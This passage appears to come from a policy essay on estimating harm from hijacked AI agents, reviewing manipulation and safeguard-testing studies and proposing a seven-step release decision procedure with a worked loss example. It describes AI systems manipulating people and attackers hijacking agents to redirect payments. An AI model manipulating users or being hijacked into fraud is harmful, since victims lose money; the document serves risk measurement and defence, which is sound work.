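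Google DeepMind (2026) measures how often a model attempts manipulation and whether those attempts work. It randomly assigned people to use an AI instructed to manipulate them, an AI without explicit instructions to do so, or no AI. The group without AI lets researchers estimate how much the model adds, which few fraud studies can do.

Government testers have mostly looked for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving US and UK testers direct access to its classifiers' scores so they could refine their attacks. This is a good way to learn whether a determined attacker can get through, but it can't show how many will try or what their victims will lose. CAISI's advice to examine hijacking tasks one by one is more useful for measuring harm. Industry guidance has the same priorities as the developers' frameworks. The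 Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) discusses which safeguards are sufficient.

Developers investigate smaller-scale abuse after release. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) judges AI's contribution to each case by whether it let attackers work faster, reach more targets or go deeper. The report covers only selected cases, so it can't provide a total for such abuse.

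### A decision procedure

A developer could combine the measures in seven steps, and should fix the limits in step 6 before it sees the results.

1. Describe the harm: who could lose what, and whether losses add up, matter only past a threshold, or become a disaster with a single success.
2. Estimate how many attempts attackers will make after the release, as a range. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest asking whether the model cuts attackers' costs, lets them reach more people, requires little skill or helps them evade defences.
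3. Measure the attack success rate for each product and type of attack, using attackers who adapt and a realistic attempt budget. Use the upper end of the confidence interval, and check what share of traffic the safeguards cover.
4. Multiply the number of attempts by the success rate, the share of successes that lead to a loss, and the average loss. Then estimate how much of that harm would have happened without the release, and report both figures.
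5. Estimate the cost of a shared failure from the moment it begins until the developer can stop it.
6. Reject any release that exceeds the limits on the chance of a disaster, the loss in one day, or the yearly risk to any person or group.
7. From the remaining options, including not releasing, choose the one with the greatest net benefit after fraud losses, the cost of wrongful blocks and the cost of the safeguards.

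Suppose the developer of Releases A and B sets a limit of $5 million in losses on any day. Release A meets it easily. Release B meets it only if the developer can stop a failure within six hours. If stopping a failure takes three hours, a bad day costs $2.5 million, and average losses fall to $25,000 a day. With $400,000 added for wrongful blocks, Release B's total is $425,000, compared with $500,000 for Release A. People over 75 also now lose less under Release B, $15,000 a day compared with $40,000. If the two releases are equally useful and their safeguards cost the same, the developer should choose B.

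The choice therefore depends on how fast the developer can respond. The developer should estimate this from drills or past incidents, since Anthropic's fixes took longer than it had hoped. Attackers may also rush to exploit a failure before it is fixed. If they make attempts four times as fast, the developer has 90 minutes before losses reach $5 million.

After release, the developer should track the number of attempts, confirmed hijackings and wrongful blocks; the size of losses and who suffers them; the time it takes to fix a failure; and the share of traffic its safeguards cover. It will need banks' help to learn about losses. If any of these measures moves outside the range that justified the release, the developer should repeat the calculation.

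The developer also needs a way to detect a shared failure quickly. On a bad day, attackers would hijack about 4,200 of Release B's agents an hour. If 1% of victims reported it within the hour, the developer would get about 42 reports, after months with none. But many people might not notice a missing $200 for a week, and by then the losses would have reached the full $20 million. A sudden rise in payments to new recipients would show up sooner. The developer could then pause such payments automatically while someone investigates, and count the delays to legitimate payments as part of the release's harm.
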